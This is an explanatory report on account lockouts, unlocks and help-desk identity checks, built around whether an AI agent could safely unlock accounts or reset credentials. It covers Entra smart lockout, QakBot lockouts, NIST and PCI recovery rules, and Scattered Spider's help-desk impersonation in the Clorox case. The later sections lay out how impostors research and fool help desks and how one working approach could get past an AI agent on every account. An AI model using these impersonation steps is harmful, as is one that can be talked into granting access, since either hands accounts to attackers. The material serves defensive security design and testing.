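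The home router works in much the same way. After a successful login, the proxy issues a token, which the router stores and attaches to the user's next login attempt.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on a small network of virtual machines, with 20 trials per condition. Valid tokens and codes let the user in every time during an attack, and invalid ones failed every time. The router's token added about 180 milliseconds to a login and the typed code about 80, delays that most people wouldn't notice.

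These times don't measure most of the work and risk that the design would create for an employer. Someone has to supply the routers or teach employees to use the codes. The proxy also needs administrator rights over accounts and the encryption keys of the servers behind it, which makes it a valuable target. The account is briefly unlocked while the proxy checks Maria's password, and the trials did not include an attacker who submitted a correct guess during that time.

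The typed code has an advantage at the help desk, though. Liu and colleagues suggest using an ordinary identifier, such as an employee number, and note that support staff could remind a caller of it. If the caller is an impostor, he gains five more guesses in that pool, or the ability to lock it, and the administrator can change the code. An agent that could only remind people of their codes would not need the power to unlock anything.

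The researchers also considered keeping account names private, so that attackers wouldn't know which name to lock. This requires no extra computation, but employees would have to remember a second name, and colleagues who share files would need a different way to refer to each other. Changing every account name in a large organization would also be disruptive.

### Microsoft's smart lockout

Microsoft Entra's smart lockout uses a version of the separate-counter idea, with one failure count for locations familiar from a user's earlier logins and another for unfamiliar ones. According to Elastic's *Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected*, documentation for a security monitoring product, Entra recognizes locations by IP address and allows more failures from familiar ones. A stranger guessing passwords from abroad can therefore lock Maria's account for unfamiliar locations while she keeps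 working at her usual desk.

The first lock lasts one minute by default. If the next attempt after it expires also fails, the account locks again, and the locks get longer. Microsoft keeps the rate of increase secret so that attackers can't plan around it. Longer locks are very effective against guessing, but they make it easier to lock someone out deliberately, because after the first ten failures an attacker needs only one wrong password to trigger each new lock. Maria's protection depends almost entirely on Entra recognizing her location.

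Using locations and devices to tell genuine users from attackers will sometimes fail. *DALock* points out that honest users travel and log in from different devices at unusual times, while an attacker with a botnet can imitate their locations. Microsoft doesn't promise that smart lockout will never lock out a genuine user, and its description gives no figure for how often it does. To sign in from a new place, a user must enter the right password, and the account must not have many earlier failures from unfamiliar places. She can't prevent those failures if a stranger has been guessing her password.

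Microsoft recommends its self-service password reset for locked-out users. Techzine's *Microsoft is tightening password reset security in Entra ID* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to limit the service, from September 7, 2026, to verification methods that users have registered in advance. Microsoft said about 86% of the service's users had already registered one. The rest would have to do so or ask their IT department for help, so the change could send more locked-out users to the help desk.

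Smart lockout stores a scrambled form of the last three wrong passwords and doesn't count repeats, so a phone that keeps sending Maria's old password won't lock her account. It can't do this where a company's own servers check the passwords for Entra.

In that arrangement, Microsoft also advises companies to set the lockout threshold on their own servers at two or three times the cloud threshold, and to make the cloud lock last longer. The cloud then stops an attack before it reaches the company's servers. This wouldn't have protected the company in the 2019 test, because the attackers went straight to login pages that used its own servers.

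An agent handling these cases can't tell from the error code alone whether an account is locked. Entra uses code 50053 for smart lockout, but Microsoft says it returns the same code when it blocks a suspicious IP address, whether or not the password was right. Unlocking Maria's account would not unblock an IP address.

### The April 2025 Entra lockouts

Protective systems sometimes lock people out when nobody is attacking their accounts. On the weekend of April 19 and 20, 2025, administrators at many organizations found that Entra had blocked users because their credentials had supposedly leaked. Some of those users had no password, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*.

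In a notice to customers explaining the lockouts, Microsoft said it discovered on April 18 that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens, which let an application stay signed in without asking for the password again. It had meant to log only information about the tokens. Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. In doing so, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have been compromised, and Entra blocked accounts because of those alerts. The company said it had no indication that anyone had gained unauthorized access to the tokens.

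Many administrators blamed a new Microsoft application called MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared in their systems just before the alerts. Their explanation and Microsoft's may describe the same event, although Microsoft's notice doesn't mention the application. Office 365 IT Pros found the application in its own logs, according to its article *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). It appeared at 5 a.m. UTC on April 19 and forced one user to log in again a minute later. Microsoft's notice dates the alerts to between 4 a.m. and 9 a.m. UTC on April 20, a day later, and Office 365 IT Pros could not explain the difference.

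Microsoft did not say how many accounts were blocked. It wrote in its notice that the logging error involved "a small percentage of users", which could still be many people given Microsoft's size. Office 365 IT Pros had one blocked account. An administrator quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* had about half a dozen, whose owners had little in common. Microsoft told TechRadar that it had mitigated the problem and notified all affected customers.

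Administrators could restore access by marking a user as safe, which cleared the alert and left the password unchanged, or by resetting the password. Petri advised checking when Entra had last updated each user's risk and marking as safe only those affected by this incident. That check is sensible but imperfect, since a real leak reported during the same hours would have had a similar timestamp. At Office 365 IT Pros, the blocked user suspected a false alarm but changed his password anyway, which took more effort than clearing the alert but was the right fix whether or not the alarm was false.

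Most of the evidence of an error was outside any single account. Maria's record would have shown a high risk and leaked credentials, just as it would after a real theft. To recognize the error, an administrator needed to know that other companies were reporting the same thing at the same time, but Microsoft's service status page showed no problem with Entra. An agent handling requests one at a time could have refused every affected user or, if told to treat the alerts as false, cleared anyone whose credentials really had been stolen along with the rest.

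### When malware locks the accounts

In June 2017, IBM's X-Force security research group attributed a wave of Active Directory lockouts to QakBot, a program that criminals used to steal from companies' bank accounts. At the affected organizations, hundreds to thousands of users in quick succession lost access to their computers and company servers. The criminals had no obvious reason to lock anyone out, since lockouts draw attention to the infection.

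The QakBot malware caused lockouts while trying to spread. From an infected computer, it collected account names from a company's servers and tried to use them to log in to other machines. IBM X-Force saw it try each account name as its own password, then the name spelled backwards, then a built-in list of common passwords. Where the company had set a lockout threshold, the repeated failures locked one account after another.

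Separate counters would have helped less here than against an outside attacker. The guesses came from computers inside the company, where employees also log in, so a system that treats familiar addresses as safe could have counted the guesses together with employees' own attempts. The design by Liu and colleagues would have counted QakBot's attempts in the internal pool with Maria's. The higher threshold of 100 would have delayed the lockouts but given the malware more guesses.

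Unlocking the accounts wouldn't have helped for long either, because QakBot created scheduled tasks on infected computers, one of which restarted it every seven hours. It could then resume guessing passwords until someone removed it. A help desk would see hundreds of employees who were telling the truth and knew their passwords. An agent that checked each person's identity and unlocked the account would make the right decision in every case while the infection kept spreading. Elastic's monitoring rule flags a burst of lockouts across many users as a possible coordinated attack. An agent that handles unlock requests needs the same information about lockouts across users, and a limit on how many accounts it can unlock before a person looks for a common cause.

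## What is given up when an account is unlocked

Unlocking an account gives more guesses to anyone still trying passwords on it, even if the real owner asked for the unlock. One unlock adds only a few guesses, but they add up over repeated unlocks, so the rules for ending a lock matter as much as the threshold that triggers it. A lock can end after a set time, when the owner proves her identity to the system in another way, or when an administrator or an AI agent releases it.

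### Rules for ending a lock

AC-7, the SP 800-53 control on failed logins, lets each organization choose how to respond. The organization can lock an account for a set time or until an administrator releases it, delay the next attempt, alert an administrator, or take some other action. In its discussion of the control, NIST describes automatic lockouts as usually temporary, to avoid denial of service. But later in the same paragraph, NIST writes that "Automatically unlocking an account after a specified period of time is generally not permitted", with exceptions for operational needs.

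That sentence is part of NIST's official text, though it sounds like a rule that one agency added for its own systems. NIST may have added it late without reconciling it with the rest. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-7 Unsuccessful Login Attempts* contains what looks like an older version of the discussion that lacks the sentence, and Open Security Architecture's *AC-07 Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* records that NIST expanded the discussion in the current revision. The control itself still offers a timed lock, so an organization can choose one and comply. NIST's rules for companies that hold sensitive government information, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, offer the same choice and omit the sentence.

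Some organizations combine automatic and manual unlocking. Tarleton State University's *AC-7* requires accounts to be locked for at least 15 minutes after ten failed logins, but lets the people responsible for a system require an administrator to unlock them. Dartmouth College locks users out of the second-factor service for 30 minutes if they fail to respond to nine login prompts. Its page *My account keeps getting locked out* tells anyone who can't wait to call the service desk.

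The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies that handle payment cards to lock an account after at most ten failed login attempts, for at least 30 minutes or until the user's identity is confirmed. Under the older limit of six failures, described in the council's *What is the purpose of requiring account lockout* (2014), the lock lasted 30 minutes "or until reset by the administrator". The current standard doesn't specify who confirms the identity, and the council's guidance accepts self-service tools as well as help desk staff, so an agent could do it. The standard also doesn't limit how many times a company may unlock the same account early.

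The payment card standard has stricter requirements for changing a credential than for unlocking an account. Before changing any credential, the company must verify the user's identity and have "the appropriate approval". The council says it requires the identity check because criminals call help desks, pretend to be a user and ask for a new credential.

Once a credential reaches the limit of 100 failed attempts in NIST's login guidelines, its owner must re-register it, which is closer to a credential reset than to an unlock. If an attacker makes too many attempts on both the password and another credential, NIST requires the operator to disable both. An owner who can then no longer log in at the required level of security must go through account recovery. Under these rules, an agent with permission only to unlock accounts could not restore the owner's access.

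An account's owner can sometimes log in without anyone lifting the lock. An optional addition to AC-7 lets users log in with a different credential after they reach the limit on failed attempts with the first, and sets a separate limit for the second. If Maria logs in with a passkey while her password stays locked, the attacker gets no new guesses at the password.

An agent replaces the administrator in these arrangements. Harmony's agent, for instance, needs the customer's permission to read account status and trigger unlocks. For an Okta account, it creates a ticket that starts the unlock process. Harmony's documentation does not describe a limit on how many unlocks the agent may perform.

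| How the lock ends | What happens first | What an attacker gains | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By time | Nothing except the wait | A new set of guesses after every lock | Patience |
| By the owner's proof of identity | The system checks another credential | A few guesses at the other credential | A credential registered in advance |
| By an administrator | A person checks who is asking | A new set of guesses with every unlock | An open help desk |
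| By an agent | Whatever checks the operator has built in | A new set of guesses with every unlock, possibly within seconds | A way to reach the agent |

### How many guesses each arrangement allows

With a threshold of 10 and a lock of 15 minutes, as at Tarleton State, an attacker's guess budget is the same 960 attempts a day that would keep the account locked. Suppose he has already stolen the password and is now guessing the six-digit code from the owner's phone. The code keeps changing, so every guess has a one in a million chance. Over 30 days he can make 28,800 guesses, and his chance of getting in is

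1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^28,800 ≈ 2.8%

Under the payment card rule, which sets a 30-minute lock, the attacker would have half as many guesses as with a 15-minute lock, and a chance of about 1.4%. NIST's limit of 100 guesses would cut his chance to 0.01%. A timed lock can operate within NIST's limit, but at ten guesses every 15 minutes the attacker would reach that limit after two and a quarter hours. The system would then disable the credential, unless the owner had logged in and reset the count.

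Passwords are much less secure under a timed lock. In the same two and a quarter hours, the attacker could try the 100 most common passwords, which would open around 5% of accounts by Herley and Schechter's figure. A 15-minute lock that opens by itself slows this attack but does little to prevent it.

If the lock stays until someone releases it, the budget depends on the number of unlocks instead of the clock. With a threshold of K, the attacker gets K guesses before the first lock and another K after each unlock, so for u unlocks

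total guesses = K × (1 + u)

With a lockout threshold of 10, an attacker gets a total of 20 guesses if the account is unlocked once and 100 if it is unlocked nine times. An administrator who takes hours to respond therefore unintentionally limits guessing. An agent that always unlocks the account immediately removes this limit, so the attacker can guess as fast as the login page allows unless the agent's operator sets another limit. The table compares these cases over one day for the same threshold. The last row assumes 200 attempts a minute, the rate that Liu and colleagues used in their test at a working company.

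| What happens after the first lock | Guesses in one day | Chance of hitting a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody unlocks the account | 10 | 0.001% |
| One unlock | 20 | 0.002% |
| Nine unlocks | 100 | 0.01% |
| The lock ends by itself every 15 minutes | 960 | 0.1% |
| An agent unlocks the account immediately every time | 288,000 | 25% |

The attacker can get these guesses without deceiving the agent. Maria may request every unlock herself, because the account keeps locking and she wants to work.

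A cap on unlocks per account restores the limit on an attacker's guesses. If an agent may unlock an account twice a day and only a person can unlock it after that, the attacker gets at most 610 guesses from the agent's unlocks in 30 days and has about a 0.06% chance of guessing the six-digit code.

How much an early unlock gives up also depends on whether the lock would have ended by itself. If it would have ended within 15 minutes, each early unlock gives an attacker at most ten guesses on top of the 960 a day already possible, and saves the owner at most 15 minutes. On such a system, two unlocks a day by an agent would hardly change the risk. They matter much more on a system that keeps accounts locked until someone releases them, because the organization has chosen to allow only ten guesses before that happens.

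### Unlocking while the attack continues

An unlock may also fail to help the owner. At 200 attempts a minute, an attacker makes ten wrong guesses in three seconds, which locks the account again. If the agent unlocks Maria's account and tells her to try again, the account will probably lock before she finishes typing her password.

If an attacker makes r attempts a minute, the account stays open for K ÷ r minutes after an unlock. At ten attempts a minute, Maria would have one minute. In a slow attack, unlocking can therefore give her time to sign in, and once the account locks again she may be able to keep working in programs she has already opened. In a fast attack, she has almost no time to sign in, and the attacker gets ten more guesses. If the failures were her own mistakes, the account stays open until she makes more of them.

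An agent could watch the account for the first minute after an unlock. If the account locks again, something is still sending wrong passwords, and another unlock is unlikely to help. The cause may be Maria's own devices rather than an attack. Dartmouth names saved passwords as one of the main reasons for repeated lockouts after a password reset, and tells users to check every laptop, phone and tablet. If it is an attack, the helper has to stop the guesses or give Maria a way in that the attacker can't use. One option in NIST's discussion of AC-7 is to let a user log in only from specified IP addresses.

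Maria may be able to help tell the two apart. Under another control in SP 800-53, the system shows users, after they log in, how many failed attempts there have been since their previous successful login. If the system reports 30 and she remembers three, something else made the other 27. An agent could ask her how many of the failures were hers before unlocking the account, although an impostor could claim them all.

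### What waiting costs

Keeping people locked out also takes up time. The University of Birmingham's *The Cost of Password Resets* (2016) reports that the university's service desk dealt with 14,675 forgotten passwords in a year, each taking around five minutes from the user's call until they regained access. The university calculated that this took nearly 51 days of service desk time and another 51 days of lost time for the staff and students who called. These are 24-hour days, so each figure equals about 153 eight-hour working days.

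Other organizations have had a similar load. Rains (2012) reported a survey of 339 respondents by HDI, an organization for people who work in technical support. On average, about 30% of requests to support centers concerned password resets. The share was below 10% at a fifth of the centers and above 30% at more than a third. The survey is old, and self-service password resets may have reduced the share since.

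Self-service reset pages don't remove the problem. In *Assessing the User Experience of Password Reset Policies in a University*, Parkin, Driss and colleagues (2016) analyzed 30 months of records from a university with about 10,000 staff and more than 20,000 students. Users vastly preferred the self-service system to the help desk, but four attempts to recover access failed for every one that succeeded. The records also missed much of the effort that users described in interviews. Parkin and colleagues note that the people who manage such systems have little incentive to look into the time users lose, because it doesn't come out of their budget. An employer that counts only help desk hours will therefore underestimate the time lost to lockouts.

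These figures support trying an agent, which could explain to a confused user why an attempt failed, even at night. Web forms often explain this badly. If honest users fail four times out of five, the agent also shouldn't treat one failed recovery attempt as strong evidence of an impostor.

Help desk requests can also arrive all at once. *An Empirical Analysis of Enterprise-Wide Mandatory Password Updates* (Mirian, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a university that made its employees change their passwords in 2021. Of the 9,744 active users in the study, 528 missed the deadline, and the university replaced their passwords with random ones. The campaign produced 919 help desk requests from 762 people, even though employees could change or reset their passwords online. The university had spread its notices over several weeks, starting with a small group and adding larger ones as it became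 more confident that it could handle the problems. A help desk cannot spread out the work this way when an attack locks thousands of accounts.

These figures are mainly for forgotten or changed passwords, and none is for unlocks alone. The best evidence for automation is therefore about credential resets, which give an impostor more than an unlock does. The Birmingham desk restored access within about five minutes of a call, so an agent would save little time per call while the desk was open.

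Suppose, purely for illustration, that an hour of anyone's time costs $40. Ten minutes of combined staff and user time would then cost $6.67 per call, or about $98,000 a year for Birmingham's 14,675 calls. An agent could save no more than that on these calls, even if it were free and instant. If giving an account to an impostor causes a loss of $20,000, five wrongly granted resets in a year would cost $100,000, which is more than the agent could save.

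### A rule for weighing the two risks

The same comparison can be made for a single request. Let p be the probability that the person asking is the owner, and q the chance that the action lets an impostor in. L is the loss if that happens, and W is what it costs when an honest owner has to wait for help some other way. If the agent acts, the expected loss is the chance of an impostor times the chance that he gets in times L. If it doesn't act, the expected loss is the chance that the person is honest times W, since making an impostor wait costs nothing. The agent should therefore act if

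(1 − p) × q × L < p × W

The table shows this calculation for invented values of p = 0.99, L = $20,000 and W = $100. At $40 an hour, W equals two and a half hours of lost work.

| | Plain unlock | Credential reset |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action lets an impostor in (q) | 0.001 | 1 |
| Expected loss if the agent acts | $0.20 | $200 |
| Expected loss if the person has to wait | $99 | $99 |
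| Result | Act | Don't act |
| Lowest p at which the agent should act | about 17% | about 99.5% |

The last row comes from writing the rule in terms of odds:

p ÷ (1 − p) > q × L ÷ W

For the unlock, the right side is 0.2, so the agent could act even if only one in five people who asked was honest. For the reset, the right side is 200, so the agent needs odds of more than 200 to 1 that the caller is the owner. An agent that is right 99 times out of 100 isn't accurate enough, because its odds are only 99 to 1.

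The requirement is stricter when waiting costs less. If the alternative is a five-minute call like those at Birmingham, W is about $6.67, and the reset needs odds of 3,000 to 1, while the unlock needs only 3 to 1. The values also differ between accounts and over time. The day before payroll, keeping Maria waiting costs more, but an impostor in her account could also do more damage.

### Where the rule can mislead

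The rule as written leaves out the attacker who never contacts the agent. If the requester is certainly Maria, p is 1 and the expected loss from acting is zero. But someone else may be guessing her password, and the unlock gives him ten more tries. A more complete rule adds this risk on the left. With a as the chance that someone is still attacking the account and g as the chance that the extra guesses succeed, it becomes

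(1 − p) × q × L + p × a × g × L < p × W

If the requester is certainly Maria, this reduces to a × g × L < W. Ten guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the expected loss is only $0.20 even if an attack is certainly under way. If the attacker is instead guessing a password, and ten more guesses have a 0.5% chance of success, the expected loss is $100, equal to the cost of waiting. In Blocki and Zhang's collections, at least 0.5% of accounts used one of the ten most common passwords, but the attacker will usually have tried those before the first lock, so later guesses should be less likely to succeed. Herley and Schechter's odds would help estimate a, if the identity system can calculate them.

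The benefit of unlocking also shrinks during an attack. Unlocking avoids the harm of waiting only if Maria gets in, and she probably won't while the attacker is making 200 attempts a minute. The benefit is then close to zero, so the agent should leave the account locked even if the risk is small.

For a plain unlock, q can be as low as 0.001 if the impostor is only guessing, but it is close to 1 if he already has the password and there is no second factor. With p at 0.99, the agent should refuse once q exceeds about 0.5. If few impostors have a working password, q is well below that. But impostors who ask for an unlock probably aren't typical of everyone who guesses passwords, since some will have a stolen password and need only the lock removed. When there is evidence of theft, an unlock without a password change can be as dangerous as a reset.

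p won't stay at 0.99 if criminals discover that the agent is easy to fool. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a month that pass its identity check, and 100 of them come from impostors. Word gets around, and the impostors who pass the check increase tenfold to 1,000, while the 9,900 honest requests stay the same. p falls to about 0.91. The expected loss from each reset rises from $200 to about $1,835. The plain unlock still passes at q = 0.001, but now the agent should refuse if q is above about 0.05. One impostor in twenty with a working password would be enough to reach that level.

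A trial would therefore measure p before attackers had much reason to try, so the figure needs regular updating. Wrongly granted requests are also hard to count, because a successful impostor doesn't complain and the first sign may be a call from the real owner days later.

Adding up expected losses request by request also overlooks how one mistake can be repeated across many accounts. Help desk employees make different mistakes, and one of them may notice something odd and warn the others. At five minutes a call, each can handle at most 12 requests an hour. If one phrase or sequence of steps gets an impostor past an agent, it may work on every account the agent can reach, as happened when Meta's tool gave away Instagram accounts. If a company has 5,000 employees and loses $20,000 per account, the total could reach $100 million before anyone intervenes.

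A cap on the whole agent limits this loss to

accounts per hour × hours until someone notices × L

If the agent could reset only 12 accounts an hour, the pace of one busy employee, and someone noticed after three hours, the loss would be at most $720,000. But after a mass lockout of 5,000 accounts, the agent would need more than two weeks to restore them all under the same cap, so someone must be able to raise it after finding out why the accounts locked.

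## Proving identity to a help desk

Someone who has lost both her password and her phone can't log in, so a help desk has to accept some other proof of who she is before restoring her access. Anyone else who can supply that proof can get in too, so account recovery is a second way to log in, and often an easier one.

### Recovery as a second way in

Suppose an attacker has Maria's password and needs the six-digit code from her phone. With 100 guesses, his chance is 0.01%. Suppose also that the help desk would believe his story 2% of the time, which is an invented figure. If he tries both, his chance of getting in is

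1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 2.01%

Making the code ten times harder to guess would lower this only to about 2.001%, because nearly all the risk comes from the help desk.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement of lost credentials as the weak point in many login systems. The operator often has few ways left to check who someone is, and the cost of running call centers encourages cheaper, less secure methods. If people help with recovery, attackers can also try to talk them into granting access. Under the guidelines, one factor must never be enough to obtain another. If Maria's password alone let her register a new phone, a thief who had the password would soon have both factors.

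An operator can also refuse to offer recovery beyond a certain point. IDPro, an association for digital identity professionals, says that a Reddit user who no longer has the password, the second-factor devices or the backup codes loses the account for good. Maria's employer can hardly do that to its payroll clerk, but it can ask her to come to the office, which Reddit can't easily ask of its users.

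### NIST's recovery rules

NIST wrote its rules for US government systems, but other organizations may adopt them. Under these rules, a forgotten password doesn't always call for account recovery. A user who can still log in with a passkey does so and registers a new password. Operators should encourage users to keep at least two ways of logging in, so that fewer need recovery.

For those who do, NIST recognizes four methods:

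- Saved recovery codes, which users receive when they enroll and keep offline, for example on paper. Each code contains at least 64 random bits, far too many to guess, and works only once.
- Issued recovery codes, which the operator sends to an address it has already verified. These need at least six digits. They expire after 10 minutes if sent by text message or phone call, 24 hours by email, 21 days by post within the contiguous United States and 30 days by post elsewhere.
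- Recovery contacts, people the user has chosen in advance, who receive a code and pass it on. The operator may allow an extra 24 hours for this.
- Repeated identity proofing, in which the user goes through the original identity checks again. If the operator kept good copies of the evidence or a biometric sample, it may repeat only the part that matches the person to them.

The limit on failed login attempts also applies to saved and issued codes.

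How much proof the owner needs depends on the account's assurance level. Level 1 requires one factor at login, and levels 2 and 3 require two. At level 3, the factors must include a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device and doesn't work on fake login pages.

| Highest login level of the account | What the owner must provide to recover it |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | One recovery code, whether saved, issued or sent to a contact |
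| Level 2 | Two codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus a working single-factor credential, or repeated identity proofing |
| Level 3, with an ordinary identity check at enrollment | The same as for level 2 |
| Level 3, with the strictest identity check at enrollment | A biometric match with a sample collected in person at enrollment |

Under the option of one recovery code plus a working credential, the recovery code can be texted to the same phone that generates Maria's login codes. Read literally, the rule would let a thief holding her unlocked phone supply both. The option of two recovery codes is safer because they must come from different methods. A texted code and an emailed code count as one method, since both are issued codes, so Maria would also need a saved code or help from a contact.

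Recovering an account can be easier than logging in to it. For example, NIST prohibits operators from emailing second-factor codes for login but allows them to email recovery codes. At Maria's company, a recovery code sent to her work email would be no use while she is locked out of that email.

After every recovery, the operator must notify the owner, normally at all the email addresses and phone numbers on file for notices. It must also send a letter if the account is at level 3, or if the recovery code went to the only other address for notices. Without the letter, a thief who had taken over Maria's phone number could receive both the code and the warning. The notice must explain what to do if the owner didn't request the recovery. But NIST doesn't require the operator to wait for a reply before activating the new credential, so the owner may find out only after the thief has logged in.

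A conversation with a help desk isn't one of the four methods. NIST lets an operator add its own method, such as contact with a representative, but the operator has to base it on a risk analysis and document it. The requirements for levels 2 and 3 don't mention such methods. A help desk that follows those requirements strictly would still ask Maria for codes or repeat the identity check, however convincing she sounded. An AI agent could collect the codes as well as a person could.

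### How Scattered Spider works on help desks

Scattered Spider is a criminal group that steals data from large companies and extorts them, sometimes after encrypting their systems. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory by the FBI and CISA, describes how the group targets companies and their contracted help desks. The two US agencies revised the advisory in July 2025 with partners in Britain, Canada and Australia.

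The attackers first use business websites and social media to work out what a particular employee does. They add personal details from leaked databases and commercial search tools, and sometimes buy stolen passwords. They may also persuade a phone company to move the employee's number to a SIM card they control (a SIM swap).

Then they make a series of phone calls, first to find out what steps the help desk requires for a password reset. Next, they ask employees and help desk staff for the information about the target that they need to complete those steps. Finally, they call the help desk, posing as the target, and ask it to reset the password or move the second factor to a new device. Once inside, they register their own second factors so that they can get back in.

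A clerk who takes one of these calls may see nothing wrong, because the first caller only asks how resets work and the last one answers every question correctly. To see the pattern, the help desk would have to connect calls that different people may have taken on different days.

The FBI and CISA recommend phishing-resistant second factors, lockouts after repeated failed attempts, and training against phone scams. They don't set out a procedure for checking a caller's identity, though they refer to recommendations that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2025. This omission is serious because even the best second factor stops protecting an account if a help desk replaces it for a stranger.

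### The Clorox calls

In July 2025, Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, sued the IT services company Cognizant over a cyberattack in August 2023. Cognizant had run Clorox's help desk since 2013. According to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, several reports linked the attack to Scattered Spider.

Clorox says it had given Cognizant a simple procedure for verifying callers. Help desk staff were supposed to use a system called MyID or, if that wasn't available, ask callers for their username and their manager's name. According to the complaint, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), the attacker phoned the help desk and asked for credentials, without using any sophisticated technique.

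The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes what allegedly happened instead. The caller asked for a new Okta password. The clerk told him to connect to the company's private network first, and he said he didn't have that password either. The clerk reset both passwords. The caller then said his Microsoft second factor wasn't working, and the clerk reset that too, still without checking who he was.

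Insurance Journal (2025) quotes part of a transcript from the lawsuit. When the caller said he couldn't connect without a password, the clerk answered, "So let me provide the password to you OK?"

The caller rang again the same day. He had used his new access to find a more trusted employee, who worked in IT security, and now pretended to be that person (Anderson, 2025, *After $380M hack, Clorox sues its “service desk” vendor for simply giving*). SecurityWeek reports that over several calls, Cognizant's staff reset Okta passwords and helped the attackers reset second factors for Okta and Microsoft.

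Clorox wants $380 million plus punitive damages. CPO Magazine reports that Clorox says the attack "debilitated" its corporate network and "paralyzed" its business operations. Clorox also accuses Cognizant of mishandling the attack once it was under way, so the whole sum can't be attributed to a few careless resets alone.

Cognizant told CRN that Clorox had an "inept internal cybersecurity system" and had hired Cognizant only for a narrow set of help desk services, which Cognizant had "reasonably performed". It said it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The statement didn't address the transcripts, which are the strongest part of Clorox's case, although they are incomplete and Clorox chose them.

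Even if Cognizant's staff had followed the procedure, the attackers might have succeeded. MyID may have been a much better check, but the procedure allowed staff to fall back on a manager's name and a username. Scattered Spider's usual research could reveal the manager's name, and a username is often easy to guess from a person's real name.

### What a good check has to achieve

A check is useful only if owners pass it much more often than impostors. By Bayes' rule,

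odds that the caller is genuine after the check = odds before × (share of owners who pass ÷ share of impostors who pass)

In the earlier example, with $20,000 at stake and a five-minute wait as the alternative, a reset needed odds of 3,000 to 1 that the caller owned the account. If one caller in 100 is an impostor, the odds before any identity check are 99 to 1, so owners have to pass the check about 30 times as often as impostors. If 95% of owners pass, no more than about 3% of impostors can pass.

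Asking for the manager's name does little against Scattered Spider. A prepared impostor knows the name as well as Maria does, so a correct answer hardly changes the odds that the caller is Maria. The question does stop less prepared attackers, possibly including the one who called Clorox's help desk.

Help desks can use stronger checks, but each of them has a weakness.

| Check | What an impostor needs | Main weakness |
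|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number already on file | Control of the employee's phone number | SIM swaps, or a changed number in the records |
| Asking the manager to confirm | A deceived manager, or the manager's account | The manager may approve without contacting the employee |
| A video call | A convincing face and voice | Imitation software |
| A visit in person | A willing accomplice and perhaps a forged ID | Remote employees may live far away |

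In a call-back, the clerk hangs up and dials the number in the company's records. This stops a caller who relies only on a convincing story, but the number must have been on file before the attack began. According to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*, the Clorox attackers, once inside, changed the phone numbers that received login codes by text. A help desk that took its call-back numbers from the same records would then be calling the attackers. NIST treats changing such a number as registering a new credential, with the same checks. It also advises operators to check for a recent SIM change before sending a login code by phone, and a help desk could do the same before calling back.

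The help desk can ask Maria's manager to confirm the request, since the manager knows her and can ask her about it. This works best if the manager contacts Maria through a channel the caller doesn't control. An approval button or a chat message is weaker, because Scattered Spider uses companies' internal messaging tools to deceive employees and could write to the manager from an account it had already taken over. The help desk should also contact the manager itself, because if it accepts a call from someone claiming to be the manager, it has to verify that caller's identity too.

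IDPro points out that in-person identity checks are still open to fraud, but that attacks at scale are much less likely than online. An attacker can phone 50 companies in a week, but doing the same in person would take people willing to walk into 50 offices, show their faces and risk arrest.

Administrators' accounts justify the most inconvenient checks, because whoever controls one can often reset other people's credentials. The second person allegedly impersonated at Clorox worked in IT security, which shows why an attacker would move on to such accounts. An employer could require an in-person visit before resetting them, or a call-back and a second approver. It could also stop the ordinary help desk from resetting them. NIST's strictest recovery rule, which requires a biometric match with a sample collected in person, would also suit these accounts.

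### Imitated voices and faces

Software can now copy a person's voice from recordings and put someone else's face on a live video call. This undermines any check that relies on a clerk or manager recognizing Maria. Clerks at an outside contractor probably never knew her voice, so this changes little for them. It matters more for the manager, who may have approved requests mainly because the voice on the phone was familiar.

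A cloned voice doesn't help an attacker answer a call to Maria's phone, read a recovery code on a paper in her desk, or use her passkey. It can still help him indirectly, for instance if he uses it to persuade her phone company to do a SIM swap. A help desk worried about imitation should therefore ask callers to prove what they have and give little weight to how they look or sound.

Video checks are harder to judge. A clerk who compares a face on screen with an ID photo is doing a biometric check by eye, without the physical device that NIST requires alongside a biometric at login. For the strictest accounts, the biometric sample must come from a supervised session on site. A video call with neither safeguard is better than asking for a manager's name, but I wouldn't rely on it to verify an administrator.

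### Measuring whether checks work

It is easier to explain how attackers get around these checks than to say how often they do. NIST's recovery rules include no failure rates for the methods they allow. The FBI and CISA describe successful calls but do not report how many help desks refused. The Clorox case is weak evidence of how good the checks were, because Clorox alleges that staff skipped them.

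An employer could measure how often impostors get past its help desk by hiring people to call and pose as employees. To be 95% confident that no more than 3% of such callers get through, it would need about 100 test calls with no successes. If 20 callers tried and all failed, that would still be consistent with a true success rate of almost 14%. The result would also apply only to the tricks the testers thought of.

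A hundred test calls are a lot for a human help desk, and the staff would tell each other about them. With an AI agent, an employer could run thousands of attempts to fool it overnight and repeat them after every change to the model or its instructions. This is an advantage of agents, provided the testers are as inventive as criminals.

### What clerks and agents each add

A clerk can become suspicious for reasons the procedure doesn't mention. Clorox argues that the complaint about the second factor, right after two forgotten passwords, should have been a warning. A good clerk might well have stopped there, but Cognizant's clerk allegedly carried on, so an employer can't count on suspicion. A simple rule, such as refusing to replace a password and a second factor in the same conversation, would have worked better in this case.

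Clerks also slow attackers down. Scattered Spider needs several phone calls to learn how resets work, and every call takes a human attacker's time and gives someone at the help desk a chance to notice. An agent that answers questions about its procedure at any hour, in as many chats as people open, makes this research much easier. If an attacker finds an approach that works, he can use it again because the agent responds consistently.

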